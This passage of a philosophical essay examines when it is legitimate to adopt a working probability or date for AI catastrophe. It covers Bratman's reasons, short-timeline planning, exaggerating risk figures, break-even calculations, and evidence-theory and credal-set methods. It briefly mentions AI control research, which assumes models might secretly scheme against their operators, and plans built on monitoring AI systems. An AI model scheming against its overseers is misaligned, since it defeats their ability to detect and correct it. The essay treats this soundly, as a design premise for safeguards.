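Some practical reasons for adopting a working number are better than others. Bratman's account of acceptance comes from a theory of planning in which people have limited resources and need to coordinate with one another and with themselves over time. They make partial plans, fill them in later, and rule out options that conflict with what they have already settled. This works only if some questions stay closed for a while. Bratman gives five kinds of reason for closing a question, which Paglieri lists as simplicity, unequal costs of error, the needs of cooperation, special relationships, and the preconditions of planning at all.

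### Bratman's reasons applied to AI risk

Stalnaker, whom Lennertz quotes, allows people to accept a falsehood for simplicity's sake when they know that the difference from the truth won't significantly affect the answer. Suppose a careers adviser sees six people a day and cannot model AI risk for each of them. The adviser thinks the probability of catastrophe is between 5 and 20%, and uses 10% with everyone. For a biologist who would be excellent at pandemic preparedness and mediocre at AI safety, the pandemic job might be better at any probability below 40%, so the adviser knows that using 10% does no harm. But a programmer may have two offers that are equally good at 12%. At 10%, the adviser recommends the job outside AI, even though much of the adviser's own range favours the AI job, so Stalnaker's condition isn't met.

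The most tempting reason to adjust an AI risk figure, and the easiest to misuse, is that an error in one direction would do more harm than an error in the other. Researchers in the field of AI control assume that a model is scheming, that is, secretly working against its operators, and try to design safeguards that would hold anyway. They need not believe this of any particular model. They assume it for much the same reason that the builder assumes top prices, because an unnecessary safeguard causes some inconvenience, while a missing one might cause great harm. The assumption is appropriate for designing a safeguard, because the designer has to decide what the safeguard must withstand, but not for reporting how likely models are to scheme or deciding how much of a laboratory's budget should go to control. If a calculation already includes the loss from a catastrophe, raising the probability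 because of that loss counts it twice.

Which assumption is cautious also depends on the decision. Suppose one of these researchers, aged thirty, is deciding whether to pay into a pension. If a catastrophe comes, her contributions will be wasted, but that will hardly matter. If none comes and she has saved nothing, she may spend twenty years in poverty. So the cautious assumption for her pension is that there will be no catastrophe, even though the cautious assumption at work is that the model is hostile. Anyone who calls a high p(doom) "the safe assumption" should be able to specify the decision they have in mind.

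Cooperation can justify a figure that most of the group would not have chosen alone. Suppose three university groups are planning a joint five-year programme on testing AI systems. One expects AI to do most of the research in their field by 2028, another by 2032 and the third by 2045. If each follows its own date, the first will write quick tests for present models, the second will spend four years building a tool, and the third will train doctoral students, and their work won't fit together. If all three accept 2032, they can draw up one schedule without anyone changing their mind. But if they write in the programme's summary that the participating experts expect 2032, a ministry reading it will treat a compromise about scheduling as a finding.

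A working number can also help a person keep their decisions consistent over time. Lennertz retells Moss's story about someone who cannot judge whether their elderly mother would be happier living with them or with a sister in a distant city. They lean one way in the evening and the other way the next morning, so they refuse to swap five bus tickets for 5,000 air miles, then refuse to swap 5,000 air miles for six bus tickets. Accepting both trades would have left them one ticket better off. Moss thinks that changing one's mind like this can be perfectly rational. Lennertz also allows some changes, but holds that frequent and effortless switching defeats the purpose of acceptance because it leaves a person too divided to deliberate and act. A doctoral student who changes her p(doom) and her thesis topic after every new AI model will not finish a thesis, so she has a good reason to settle on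 a figure for the year. That reason no longer applies if something happens that makes changing her plans worthwhile despite the time and effort of starting again.

Special relationships justify much less. In Bratman's example, loyalty to an accused friend can justify assuming the friend's innocence when choosing guests for a dinner party, but not when deciding a verdict on a jury. Suppose the friend runs safety testing at an AI company and insists that its safeguards keep the risk of catastrophe below 1%. A colleague might take this for granted over dinner, out of loyalty, but should not write 1% in the company's risk assessment. The assessment is much more like a jury's verdict, since strangers will bear the consequences if the figure is wrong. Family ties can also affect what a person plans for. Parents who save for a child's education take it for granted that the child will grow up, whatever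 they think of AI. But love for the child is no reason to use a low figure when deciding how much a government should spend on prevention.

Bratman's last reason for assuming something is that planning cannot start without it. The soldier who doubts he will live through the day has to assume he will in order to plan his tour of the battlefield. That assumption does not settle whether he should make the tour. Paglieri points out that a man with no sense of duty might reasonably lie low in a trench.

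An AI safety researcher can be in a similar position. Suppose she thinks it 80% likely that no technical method will make advanced AI safe in time. When she compares two technical projects, she can assume that some method will work, because neither project will matter otherwise. But if she is choosing between technical research and campaigning for an international treaty, she needs her real estimate, because the assumption leaves out the 80% of cases where no method works, and the treaty's main advantage is that it might help in those cases. Her assumption also treats it as certain that some method will work, so it doesn't support a figure such as 10%.

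### Acting before the question is settled

Some people act on AI risk without adopting any figure. In September 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, a recent Fields medallist who had announced he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety, said he was setting up a Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, agreed to join its scientific advisory panel. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains that he is not an expert and was less worried than Tsimerman, but joined because he did not know how worried he ought to be. With so much at stake, he wanted as many people as possible to think seriously about the question, and he thought mathematicians had suitable training.

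This is a good reason, and it would have been harder to see if Gowers had first adopted a working probability of, say, 5%. His ignorance was part of the reason to join, because an inquiry is most valuable to people who don't know the answer and might act differently if they did.

Gowers does calculate that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. This requires no p(doom), only an estimate of the reduction and the assumption that the risk is at least that large. The reduction is just as hard to estimate, though, and 0.1% seems a lot to expect from one institute. But even if the true reduction is a thousand times smaller, the expected number of lives saved is still about 8,000, which is plenty to justify some meetings of an advisory panel. The same calculation would be a much weaker guide for someone deciding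 whether to give up mathematics, as Tsimerman did, because that is a far greater sacrifice and the alternatives might do more good.

### Planning for short timelines

Some people who work on AI safety similarly accept a date. They plan on the premise that *timelines*, meaning how long it will be before AI transforms the world, are short. In one such exercise, from two or three years before 2027, a company says it expects to build AI that can replace its top researchers by 2027. It promises to carry out any safety plan that delays it by no more than three months. The task is to devise that plan.

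The researcher who posed this question regarded 2027 as a median estimate. People who expected to have longer needed only to agree that the date was plausible, perhaps more than 10% likely, since that is enough to make a plan worth having. For them, the date was a premise for one document. The date shaped the plan, which gave priority to keeping AI systems' written reasoning legible, monitoring what the systems do, and protecting them from theft. The plan ranked fundamental research lower, on the grounds that waiting for fundamental answers was too risky with so little time.

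The exercise also assumed that no company would stop racing and that no major breakthrough in alignment would occur. One critic objected that it further assumed that governments would not act in time. A plan built on that premise leaves out work that might get them to act. More generally, a planner who assumes that help will not come will not plan to ask for it. The objection does not apply to assuming an early date, which leaves open what governments might do.

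*Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues against planning on any single date because informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident of a narrow range, and many forecasters are very uncertain themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario and a leading advocate of short timelines, has a median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but his 80% interval runs from 2027 to beyond 2050. His distribution gives a 28% chance of transformative AI arriving in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later. Someone who planned only for the next term because it is the most likely would be unprepared in almost two out of three cases.

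Forethought considers whether to write a book. Planning, writing and publishing a book, and waiting for it to have an effect, takes about five years, and the essay puts the chance of transformative AI arriving within that time at one in five. If the book would be worthless in that case, its expected value falls by 20%. It is still a better choice than a quick project that loses no value, provided it would otherwise have done more than 1.25 times as much good. A writer who accepted 2029 as the date would never start the book. Forethought guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years to have an effect should stick with it about half the time. This calculation leaves out the possibility that safety work is more valuable now, while few people are doing it, than it will be later. The essay treats that as a separate reason for working on short projects.

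Forethought also recommends that governments and academics hedge by putting more effort into planning for early arrival than its probability alone would warrant, because that is when the world would be least prepared. This changes how effort is divided to reflect the unequal stakes, but leaves the chance of arrival within five years at one in five.

The short-timeline plan and the case for broad timelines are compatible if different people use them. A team writing a plan for 2027 can accept that date throughout, and another team can accept 2040. A funder who divides money between the two teams should accept neither date, because the funder has to decide how much each possibility deserves. An individual choosing a career is more like the funder than either team.

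### Motivation, belonging and comfort

An athlete may run faster if she believes she will win against the odds. In *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, Soter discusses cases like this, where someone seems to have a practical or moral reason to believe what the evidence does not support. People can't believe things at will, so Soter suggests that these may be reasons for acceptance instead. On this account, a person who accepts something contrary to their belief stops the belief from having its usual effects on thought and action, through the same mental mechanisms people use to regulate their emotions. The athlete still thinks she will probably lose, but she keeps that belief from affecting how she runs.

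A researcher whose project has a one in ten chance of success could reasonably do the same from day to day. But she should use the real odds when deciding whether to take the project on, just as the athlete should when deciding which races to enter.

Motivation is a bad reason to adjust a probability of catastrophe. An athlete's confidence can help her succeed, but a researcher who accepts 50% instead of 10% to motivate herself learns nothing about which work to do. The most motivating figure also varies with temperament. One person works hardest at 50%, while another despairs at 50% and works best at 2%. If each writes down the figure that suits them, their figures will differ because of temperament, even if they agree about AI.

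People may also adopt a number because they want to belong. Forethought complains that people treat timelines as a contest, pick a side, and gloat when new evidence favours it. Someone who starts work at a safety organisation and hears 20% at lunch every day may soon be saying 20% as well. This differs from the cooperation among the three university groups, which needed a common date because their work had to fit together. Colleagues can eat lunch together while disagreeing about extinction. If the new employee repeats 20% but never uses it in a decision, it isn't a working probability. Copying also misleads other people. If four employees have copied a fifth, a visitor who asks around the office will count five expert opinions when there is in effect only one.

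Comfort is harder to detect, because it often keeps people from forming an opinion. Gowers admits that part of him had resisted thinking about extinction risk because he was afraid of the moral responsibilities an answer might bring. He wondered whether, if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years, he could look his one-and-a-half-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce it. He had once avoided Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* in the same way, after someone told him that nobody could read it without becoming a vegetarian. He never read it and went on eating meat.

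A low working number can serve the same purpose. Someone who says "I just use 1%" has an answer ready and doesn't have to find out whether the evidence would lead them to 20%. Gowers, by contrast, decided to start reading when he joined the panel, and found that other people had long ago published replies to most of his old arguments against the risk.

Forethought describes a public official with this fault. A mayor hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and carries on as if it won't, since the experts also find it credible that it won't. The mayor's premise is consistent with the expert evidence, but the mayor acted irresponsibly by choosing it because it was pleasant. A planner whose credence in an AI catastrophe runs from 1 to 20% could make the same mistake by settling on 1% because it requires no action. Lennertz's rule that an accepted probability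 should usually fall within one's range would not rule this out, since 1% is within the planner's range.

Comfort is a good reason to avoid thinking about AI at bedtime. Someone who does this has not accepted a working number, because they have nothing to decide then.

### Raising the figure to alarm other people

Someone whose considered credence is 5% might say 20% in public because 5% doesn't frighten anyone into acting. The philosophers Hans Jonas and Jean-Pierre Dupuy have made arguments that seem to support this, though neither is really about reporting probabilities.

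Jonas published *The Imperative of Responsibility* in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, notes that people generally credit the book with laying the theoretical foundation for the precautionary principle. Jonas argues that when forecasts about a powerful technology conflict, we should give more attention to the prophecy of doom than to the prophecy of hope, mainly because nobody is entitled to gamble with the existence of humanity. *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, stresses that the prophecy has a practical purpose. Jonas writes that it "is made to avert its coming", and that it would be very unjust to mock the alarmists afterwards because things turned out well.

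This rule is about which forecast to act on. A planner can follow it and still say openly, "I think this is unlikely, and I am planning for it anyway." In that respect it resembles the builder's rule of budgeting for top prices. It does not justify reporting a higher probability than one believes.

Jonas's rule has problems as a rule for planning. Advanced AI might end humanity, but so might an engineered pandemic that advanced AI could have helped to stop. Each side then has a prophecy of doom, and the rule gives no way to choose between them. A planner could compare how likely the two disasters are, but that means going back to ordinary probabilities. The rule also needs some lower limit on how improbable a doom may be, as does the American "one percent doctrine", which treated a 1% chance of terrorists obtaining a nuclear weapon as a certainty. Without such a limit, anyone could block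 any project by imagining a disaster it might cause.

Jonas did wonder whether an ecological crisis might call for "a new Machiavelli" and the "dangerous game of mass deception", Plato's noble lie. Dinneen reads these remarks charitably, as an attempt to alarm readers into changing their ways freely before force becomes the only option. Marianna Gensabella Furnari, whom Dinneen cites, objects that the noble lie contradicts itself because it imposes on people a responsibility that ought to come from their freedom.

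A more ordinary objection also applies to exaggerated p(doom) figures: a figure announced in public is testimony, and listeners will use it in their own decisions. If they multiply the exaggerated 20% by the full damage of a catastrophe, they will overspend on preventing it. If they learn that the speaker's real credence was 5%, they may divide the next figure they hear by four, even when the person giving it believes it.

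Jonas's defence of the alarmist makes such exaggeration hard to catch. If no catastrophe happens, the warning may have worked or may have been wrong, and the outcome alone doesn't show which. The French "collapsologists", who predict the collapse of industrial society, accept this defence. Dupuy (2020), in *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur*, criticises them but agrees that prophets of doom have an essential function, given the state of the world. The public may not accept the defence, however. Forethought expects some people to treat concern about AI as discredited if 2027 passes without incident, because many of them heard of the *AI 2027* scenario, and much of the press reported it as a sharp prediction when it was meant as an illustration.

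In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, Dupuy observes that scientists had been warning of global warming for more than 25 years while the world did little. He thinks people can know something with certainty and still fail to believe it, whereas supporters of the precautionary principle blame uncertainty for this kind of inaction. Ordinary warnings are too weak to overcome this disbelief, because they describe a disaster that will happen only if we do nothing, and so we can imagine avoiding it. Dupuy proposes that we treat the catastrophe as part of a future as fixed as the past, and look back on it as if it had already happened.

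He illustrates this with a version of the Noah story by the philosopher Günther Anders. Noah is tired of giving warnings that nobody takes seriously. He puts on sackcloth, as if in mourning, and tells a crowd that many people have died, and that they are the dead. They ask when it happened, and he answers, "Tomorrow." That evening a carpenter comes to help him build an ark, "so that it may become false".

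Dupuy concedes that this is paradoxical. If the future is fixed, any event that never happens was never possible, and nobody can have a reason to prevent the impossible. He also warns that people who succeed too well in picturing the catastrophe as fixed may forget that the point was to avoid it. He replies that the attitude is familiar. After a personal tragedy, people commonly feel that it was bound to happen, but that it was not inevitable until it did. Greek tragedy depends on the same combination of chance and destiny.

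That may be true of how people feel about tragedies, but it does not give a planner a usable premise. In the earlier example, a catastrophe would cost 100 and a precaution costing 10 would certainly prevent it. If the planner accepts that the catastrophe will happen whatever anyone does, the total loss is 110 with the precaution and 100 without it, so the planner should save the 10. If the planner accepts that it will happen *unless* someone buys the precaution, then buying it saves 90. This second premise is the ordinary conditional warning that Dupuy hoped to improve on.

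His method is more useful as an imaginative exercise. A lab's staff could spend an afternoon supposing that it is 2032 and one of their models has caused a disaster, then ask what they had overlooked. They might think of failures that nobody mentions when discussing a 5% risk. Because this is supposition rather than acceptance, they should still use 5% when they set the budget.

### Conditions for adopting a working number

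These cases suggest six conditions for legitimately adopting a working probability.

1. Some decision depends on it. The three university groups needed a common date to draw up their schedule. The new employee who repeats 20% at lunch has no use for the figure, and Gowers could join a panel without one.
2. The reason for adopting it bears on that decision, and the calculation does not already allow for it. A designer of safeguards can assume a hostile model, but a planner who has already entered the loss from extinction can't raise the probability on account of it.
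3. If it replaces a range, the planner has checked whether the rest of the range would lead to the same choice, as it does for the biologist and does not for the programmer. Where it does not, the planner needs a further reason for the figure.
4. The planner would still have adopted it if it had been unwelcome. The mayor under the volcano fails this condition.
5. It does not rule out in advance the actions that might prevent the catastrophe. The short-timeline plan left out work on getting governments to act, and a planner who regards catastrophe as destined has no reason to buy the precaution.
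6. Everyone who will rely on it knows that it is a premise. The ministry that reads 2032 as the experts' forecast does not know this, and neither does an audience that hears 20% from a speaker who believes 5%.

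## How to choose the number, or find that none is needed

A planner who has good reason to adopt a working probability should examine the decision before picking a figure for p(doom), because every plausible figure may lead to the same choice. The planner should first define the event, then calculate how probable it must be for the precaution to be worth taking, and then compare the available estimates with that threshold. The planner needs a way to pick a number only if some estimates fall above the threshold and others below it.

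### The event, the time span and the human response

Three researchers' estimates in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) differ in their time spans and conditions. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is for human extinction within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts the risk of extinction at about 50%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. If the danger were the same every year, 10% in a decade would be about 1% a year, and 70% in three years would be about 33% a year. Irving's figure can't be converted to a yearly risk because he gives no time span.

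The choice of event makes at least as much difference. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its standing panel of AI experts in May and June 2026. According to its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 some AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the median probability by 2050 was 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly. The 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritizing risks from AI* gave higher probabilities of catastrophe, above 10% within five years in 18 of 24 areas of risk. But that survey's definition of catastrophe included a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. An event that killed a tenth of humanity would kill about 800 times as many people as one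 that killed a million. A planner who takes a probability from one of these surveys has to multiply it by the loss from the event in that survey, not by the loss from extinction.

The probability should cover the period over which the precaution works. A safeguard built for present models, which will be obsolete by 2030, can only prevent catastrophes before then, so the chance of catastrophe by 2100 is irrelevant to it.

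It is easier to overlook what people will do about the danger. The calculation requires the probability of catastrophe if the planner does *not* take the precaution. Williams's condition therefore suits a legislature deciding whether to regulate, provided that nobody else would slow AI down, but not a charity choosing between two research grants, because governments may act whatever the charity does. It is also a mistake to use a forecast that already allows for the precaution. Some of the Institute's forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. Suppose a forecaster says 5% because she thinks it 80% likely that a certain law will pass and halve the risk. A legislator deciding how to vote on that law should use her figure without it, which is 8.3%.

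### The break-even probability

In the earlier example, a precaution that cost 10 was certain to prevent a loss of 100, so it was worth buying if the probability of catastrophe was above 10%. Most precautions against AI catastrophe would remove only part of the risk. Let *c* be the precaution's cost, *L* the loss from the catastrophe, *p* the probability of catastrophe without the precaution, and *r* the fraction of that probability the precaution removes. Doing without it has an expected cost of *pL*. Buying it costs *c* and leaves a probability of (1 − *r*)*p*, for an expected cost of *c* + (1 − *r*)*pL*. The two are equal at the *break-even probability*,

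*p*\* = *c* / (*rL*),

and the precaution is worth buying if *p* is higher than that.

Suppose the cost is 1, the loss is 1,000, and the precaution removes a twentieth of the risk (*r* = 0.05). Then *p*\* is 1/50, or 2%. A planner who puts the probability of catastrophe between 3% and 30% should buy the precaution, and doesn't need to choose a figure within that range. Committee members with credences of 3%, 10% and 30% can all approve the purchase without agreeing on p(doom) or even mentioning it.

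If the precaution removes only 0.5% of the risk, *r* is 0.005 and *p*\* is 20%. The planner's range now includes values above and below *p*\*, so the choice of number matters. If *r* is only 0.0005, *p*\* is 200%, so the precaution would not be worth taking even if catastrophe were certain.

The effectiveness of the precaution, *r*, therefore matters as much as the probability of catastrophe, although people ask about p(doom) much more often. A planner who can't say whether a safety programme would remove a twentieth or a two-hundredth of the risk doesn't know whether the break-even probability is 2% or 20%, and would often do better to investigate the programme's effectiveness than to refine p(doom).

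The two quantities may also be connected. Someone might think catastrophe is likely because making AI safe is nearly impossible, in which case a little extra safety research won't help much. Suppose a pessimist puts the probability of catastrophe at 30% but thinks a precaution would remove only 0.2% of that risk, while an optimist puts it at 3% and thinks the precaution would remove 5%. The precaution then lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.06 percentage points on her estimates and 0.15 on his. If it costs 1 and a catastrophe would lose 1,000, it has to lower the probability by at least 0.1 points to be worth taking. It is therefore worth taking on the optimist's estimates but not on the pessimist's, the opposite of what one would expect from their p(doom) figures alone. A planner who collects estimates of *p* from one group of experts and of *r* from another will miss this connection.

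The cost should include whatever else the money could have done. If a foundation could do twice as much good by spending the same sum on malaria nets, it should set *c* at 2, which raises the break-even probability of the first precaution from 2 to 4%. The planner's range of 3 to 30% is then no longer entirely above the threshold. Changing the estimate of the loss can move the threshold much further. Someone who counts future generations might set *L* at a million instead of a thousand, which lowers the break-even probability of the weaker precaution from 20% to 0.02%. Two people who disagree about that precaution may therefore be disagreeing about the value of the future, which a better estimate of p(doom) won't settle.

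### The spread of expert estimates

The planner now needs a range to compare with the break-even probability. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites a study in which "concerned" forecasters put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25% and sceptical ones put it at 0.1%, a 250-fold difference. Part of that gap depends on which event they are forecasting. When the study's organisers asked the same people about the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median was 32% among the concerned and 1% among the sceptics, a 32-fold difference.

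The Institute's 2026 panel gives figures for a less extreme event, and they fall between those of the sceptics and the concerned group. It gives separate estimates for different rates of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario AI is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

AI models now make such forecasts too. On the Forecasting Research Institute's website *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), several leading models each search the web every week and submit probabilities with a short rationale. The headline forecast is the median of their probabilities. The site launched in September with four models, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The table compares their median with the panel's.

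| AI catastrophe that kills about a tenth of humanity or more | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert, slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Median expert, no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Median expert, rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO, 10 September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The models' estimates differed. For 2050, Claude Opus 5 gave 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%. AIRO's figure for 2050 was 6% at launch, but Harford reports it as less than 5%. The weekly updates might explain the difference, which is a reason to note the date beside any figure taken from the site.

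It is also risky to convert between time spans by assuming a constant danger. AIRO's figures work out at roughly 0.1% a year until 2030, 0.3% a year from then until 2050, and 0.14% a year for the rest of the century. Spreading the 12.3% evenly over the years to 2100 would overestimate the danger before 2030 and underestimate it from 2030 to 2050.

If one group of forecasters had a much better record than the others, a planner could use its figure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared experts in the risks with *superforecasters*, people with excellent records at general forecasting, in a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. The two groups did equally well overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. More recently, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated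 it*, found that superforecasters had underestimated the previous 18 months of AI progress the most, and AI experts less. This is a reason to give more weight to the panel's figures for rapid progress. It is a weaker reason to trust the experts about what rapid progress would lead to, since someone who correctly predicts how fast AI improves can still misjudge whether it will kill people.

The case for AIRO is that an AI model drew level with superforecasters in July 2026 on ForecastBench, the Institute's forecasting test. That is impressive, but the test can only score questions that have already resolved, so it hasn't measured accuracy on questions about 2100. AIRO also may not be independent of the human panels, because models that search the web for evidence may find the panels' forecasts.

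For a precaution that would last until 2100, a break-even probability of 2% is below both AIRO's 12.3% and the median expert's 5%, and equal to the expert figure for slow progress. A break-even probability of 20% is above everything in the table. The concerned group's 25% is higher, but it is for a worse catastrophe, which would bring a larger loss and so have a lower break-even probability. Most of these forecasts will therefore lead to the same choice in many decisions. The sceptics' forecast is the main exception, and a planner has to decide whether their arguments are good enough to keep 0.1% in the range. The full spread from 0.1 to 25% shows how much other people disagree. A planner's own range may reasonably be narrower if they have read the arguments, and might need to be wider if they haven't.

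### Separating evidence from ignorance

Lohn thinks a single probability hides the most useful information. Imagine you have seen three sides of a six-sided die. One has a star, two are blank, and you know nothing about the other three. One side in six definitely has a star, so the *support* for a star is 1/6. (Evidence theory, the branch of mathematics Lohn draws on, calls this "Belief".) Two sides are definitely blank, so at most four could have a star, and the *plausibility* of a star is 4/6. If you had to give a probability, you could go by the three sides you have seen and say 1/3.

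Lohn suggests writing an expert's opinion about AI as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that there will be a catastrophe (*C*), certainty that there will not (*N*), and ignorance (*I*). For a star on the die, the three numbers are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Support is *C*, and plausibility is *C* + *I*. To get a probability, Lohn drops the ignorance and divides *C* by *C* + *N*.

Different opinions can then have the same probability. The concerned group's 0.25 could come from [0.25, 0.75, 0], which describes people who think they know all they need to and put the chance of catastrophe at one in four. It could also come from [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], which describes people who have almost no evidence either way, with three times as much against catastrophe as for it. The plausibility of catastrophe is 0.25 in the first case and 0.997 in the second. An official would want to know which the forecasters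 meant, because more research would be pointless in the first case but could change the probability a great deal in the second.

Triplets can also show what a disagreement is about. Lohn assigns the sceptics [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. These yield probabilities of 0.001 and 0.25, even though both groups see the same tiny amount of evidence for catastrophe, because they differ over how much evidence there is against it. This is only a mathematical possibility, since nobody asked the forecasters for triplets. Their stated reasons suggest that they disagreed about the evidence both for and against catastrophe. The concerned group was impressed that more intelligent species had driven less intelligent ones extinct, while the sceptics thought sweeping changes tend to be slow. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with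 many steps.

Lohn recommends continuing to ask experts for a probability, and also asking them how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong it is that it won't. This takes little effort and seems worth doing. Lohn concedes that the answers will still be attempts to "quantify the unknowable", and that analysts have had more practice with probabilities.

Combining triplets is harder. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain, and their evidence is independent, so that nothing is counted twice. If the rest of each opinion is ignorance, the two pieces of evidence reinforce each other, and the combined support is 1 − (0.85 × 0.80), or 32%. If the rest is certainty that there will be no catastrophe, the experts mostly agree that there won't be one. Multiplying their figures gives 0.03 for agreement on catastrophe, 0.68 for agreement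 on none, and 0.29 for conflict. Dempster's rule, a standard method, discards the conflict and scales up the rest, so support for catastrophe is 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%. Yager's rule, another standard method, treats the conflict as ignorance, so support is 3% and plausibility is 32%. Lohn calls this variety an important shortcoming. At least it shows why a planner who hears "15%" and "20%" should ask what each expert thinks about the remainder before combining them.

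### Dividing up the ignorance

If support is above the break-even probability, or plausibility is below it, the triplet should be enough to decide whether to buy a precaution. But for [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], almost any break-even probability falls between support and plausibility, so the planner needs some way of turning the triplet into one number.

Lohn's formula is one way to choose the number, but it lets a very small amount of evidence change the result greatly. If the expert's *C* rose from 0.001 to 0.003, with *N* unchanged, the probability would double from 25% to 50%, although the expert would still be ignorant about 99.4% of the matter. With no evidence, the formula divides zero by zero.

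The usual alternative in evidence theory is the *pignistic probability*, from the Latin *pignus*, a pledge or stake. Philippe Smets, who developed it, thought people should keep their evidence in a form that shows their ignorance and construct a probability only when they have to bet or decide. They then divide the unassigned weight equally among the outcomes it leaves open. This is close to a working probability, since the number is made for the decision and doesn't replace the opinion behind it.

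With two outcomes, catastrophe and no catastrophe, half the ignorance goes to each. The first triplet has no ignorance, so its pignistic probability is 0.25. The second triplet's is 0.001 plus half its ignorance, 0.498, for a total of 0.499. The two opinions were identical when the ignorance was dropped, but now the second probability is almost twice the first.

However, the result depends on how the planner lists the outcomes, so it can change without any new information about AI. "No catastrophe" covers a future in which people build advanced AI safely and a future in which they never build it. If the planner counts these separately and spreads the ignorance evenly over all three outcomes, catastrophe gets a third of it, and its probability falls to 0.333. If the planner counts "no catastrophe" as one outcome but splits catastrophe into extinction and permanent loss of control, catastrophe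 gets two thirds, and its probability rises to 0.665.

| Triplet | Ignorance dropped | Divided between two outcomes | Divided among three, with "no catastrophe" split |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.25 | 0.499 | 0.333 |

A precaution that breaks even at 20% is worth taking whichever list of outcomes is used, because every figure in the table is higher. If the precaution breaks even at 40%, whether to take it depends on the list.

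A further problem, which seems to me more serious for AI risk, is that trusting an expert less can make catastrophe look more likely. Suppose an expert's triplet is [0.2, 0.8, 0], but an analyst thinks the expert is only 30% reliable. Following Lohn, the analyst multiplies the first two numbers by 0.3 and assigns the rest to ignorance, which gives [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. The probability with ignorance dropped is still 20%, but the pignistic probability has risen from 20% to 41%. An analyst who ignored the expert entirely would get 50%. Similarly, the triplet Lohn gives the sceptics has a pignistic probability of about 25%, although their own estimate was 0.1%. Anybody who admits to being half ignorant about a danger will get at least 25% by this method, however implausible the danger. The method is reasonable for a die, whose sides are a natural list of outcomes. For AI, a planner should use it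 only after the people involved have agreed on a list, and should try at least one other list before acting on the result.

### Letting the stakes widen the range

In *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, Hill (2018) proposes a way to decide without first reducing ignorance to one number. Hill distinguishes how probable people think something is from how sure they are of that probability. Imagine two urns that contain only black and white balls. You have watched a million draws from the first, with replacement, and half were black. You know nothing else about the second. You might put the chance of drawing black at 50% for either urn, but you would be much surer of it for the first, and many people would rather bet on that one.

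Hill represents this with credal sets that fit inside one another. The smallest set contains the probabilities you would give if you were willing to rely on fairly tentative judgements. Each larger set contains more probabilities, so it commits you to less, but you are more confident in that commitment. For the first urn, every set might contain only 50%. For the second, a small set might contain only 50%, and a larger one everything from 25% to 75%.

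In Hill's model, the higher the stakes, the more confidence a belief needs before it can play a part in the decision, so an important decision calls for a larger set of probabilities. The model also needs a rule for choosing with a set, and the cautious rule is to value each option using the worst probability in it. Suppose a bet pays $1 million if the next ball is black. Stakes of that size call for the larger set, where the lowest probability of black is 50% for the first urn and 25% for the second, so the bet is worth $500,000 on the first and $250,000 on the second. If the prize is $1, you can use the smaller set, and the bet is worth 50 cents on either urn.

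Suppose the planner's best estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe is 8%. The planner is fairly confident that the probability lies between 5 and 15%, but very confident only that it lies between 3 and 30%. As before, each precaution costs 1, the loss from a catastrophe is 1,000, and one precaution removes a twentieth of the risk while the other removes a two-hundredth. Every option has its highest expected cost when the probability is highest, because even the precautions leave most of the risk in place. So the planner calculates each option's expected cost at the top of the range.

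| Range | Buy neither | Buy the stronger precaution | Buy the weaker precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% only | 80 | 77 | 80.6 |
| 5 to 15% | 150 | 143.5 | 150.25 |
| 3 to 30% | 300 | 286 | 299.5 |

The stronger precaution beats doing nothing in every row. The weaker one beats it only in the last row, the only one where the range extends above 20%. If every cost and loss were a thousand times smaller, the break-even probability would still be 20%, and standard decision theory would give the same answer. But Hill's planner might use 8% for the small decision and reject the weaker precaution, then use 3 to 30% for the large one and buy it.

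High stakes only stop the planner from relying on shaky judgements. This differs from the mistake of raising a probability because the loss would be terrible, since a planner who was very sure that the probability was 8% would have 8% in every set, whatever the stakes. Hill also separates facts from values. Experts supply the sets, and officials decide how much confidence a decision of a given size requires. Two officials can accept the same sets and disagree about the weaker precaution because one is more willing to rely on tentative judgements.

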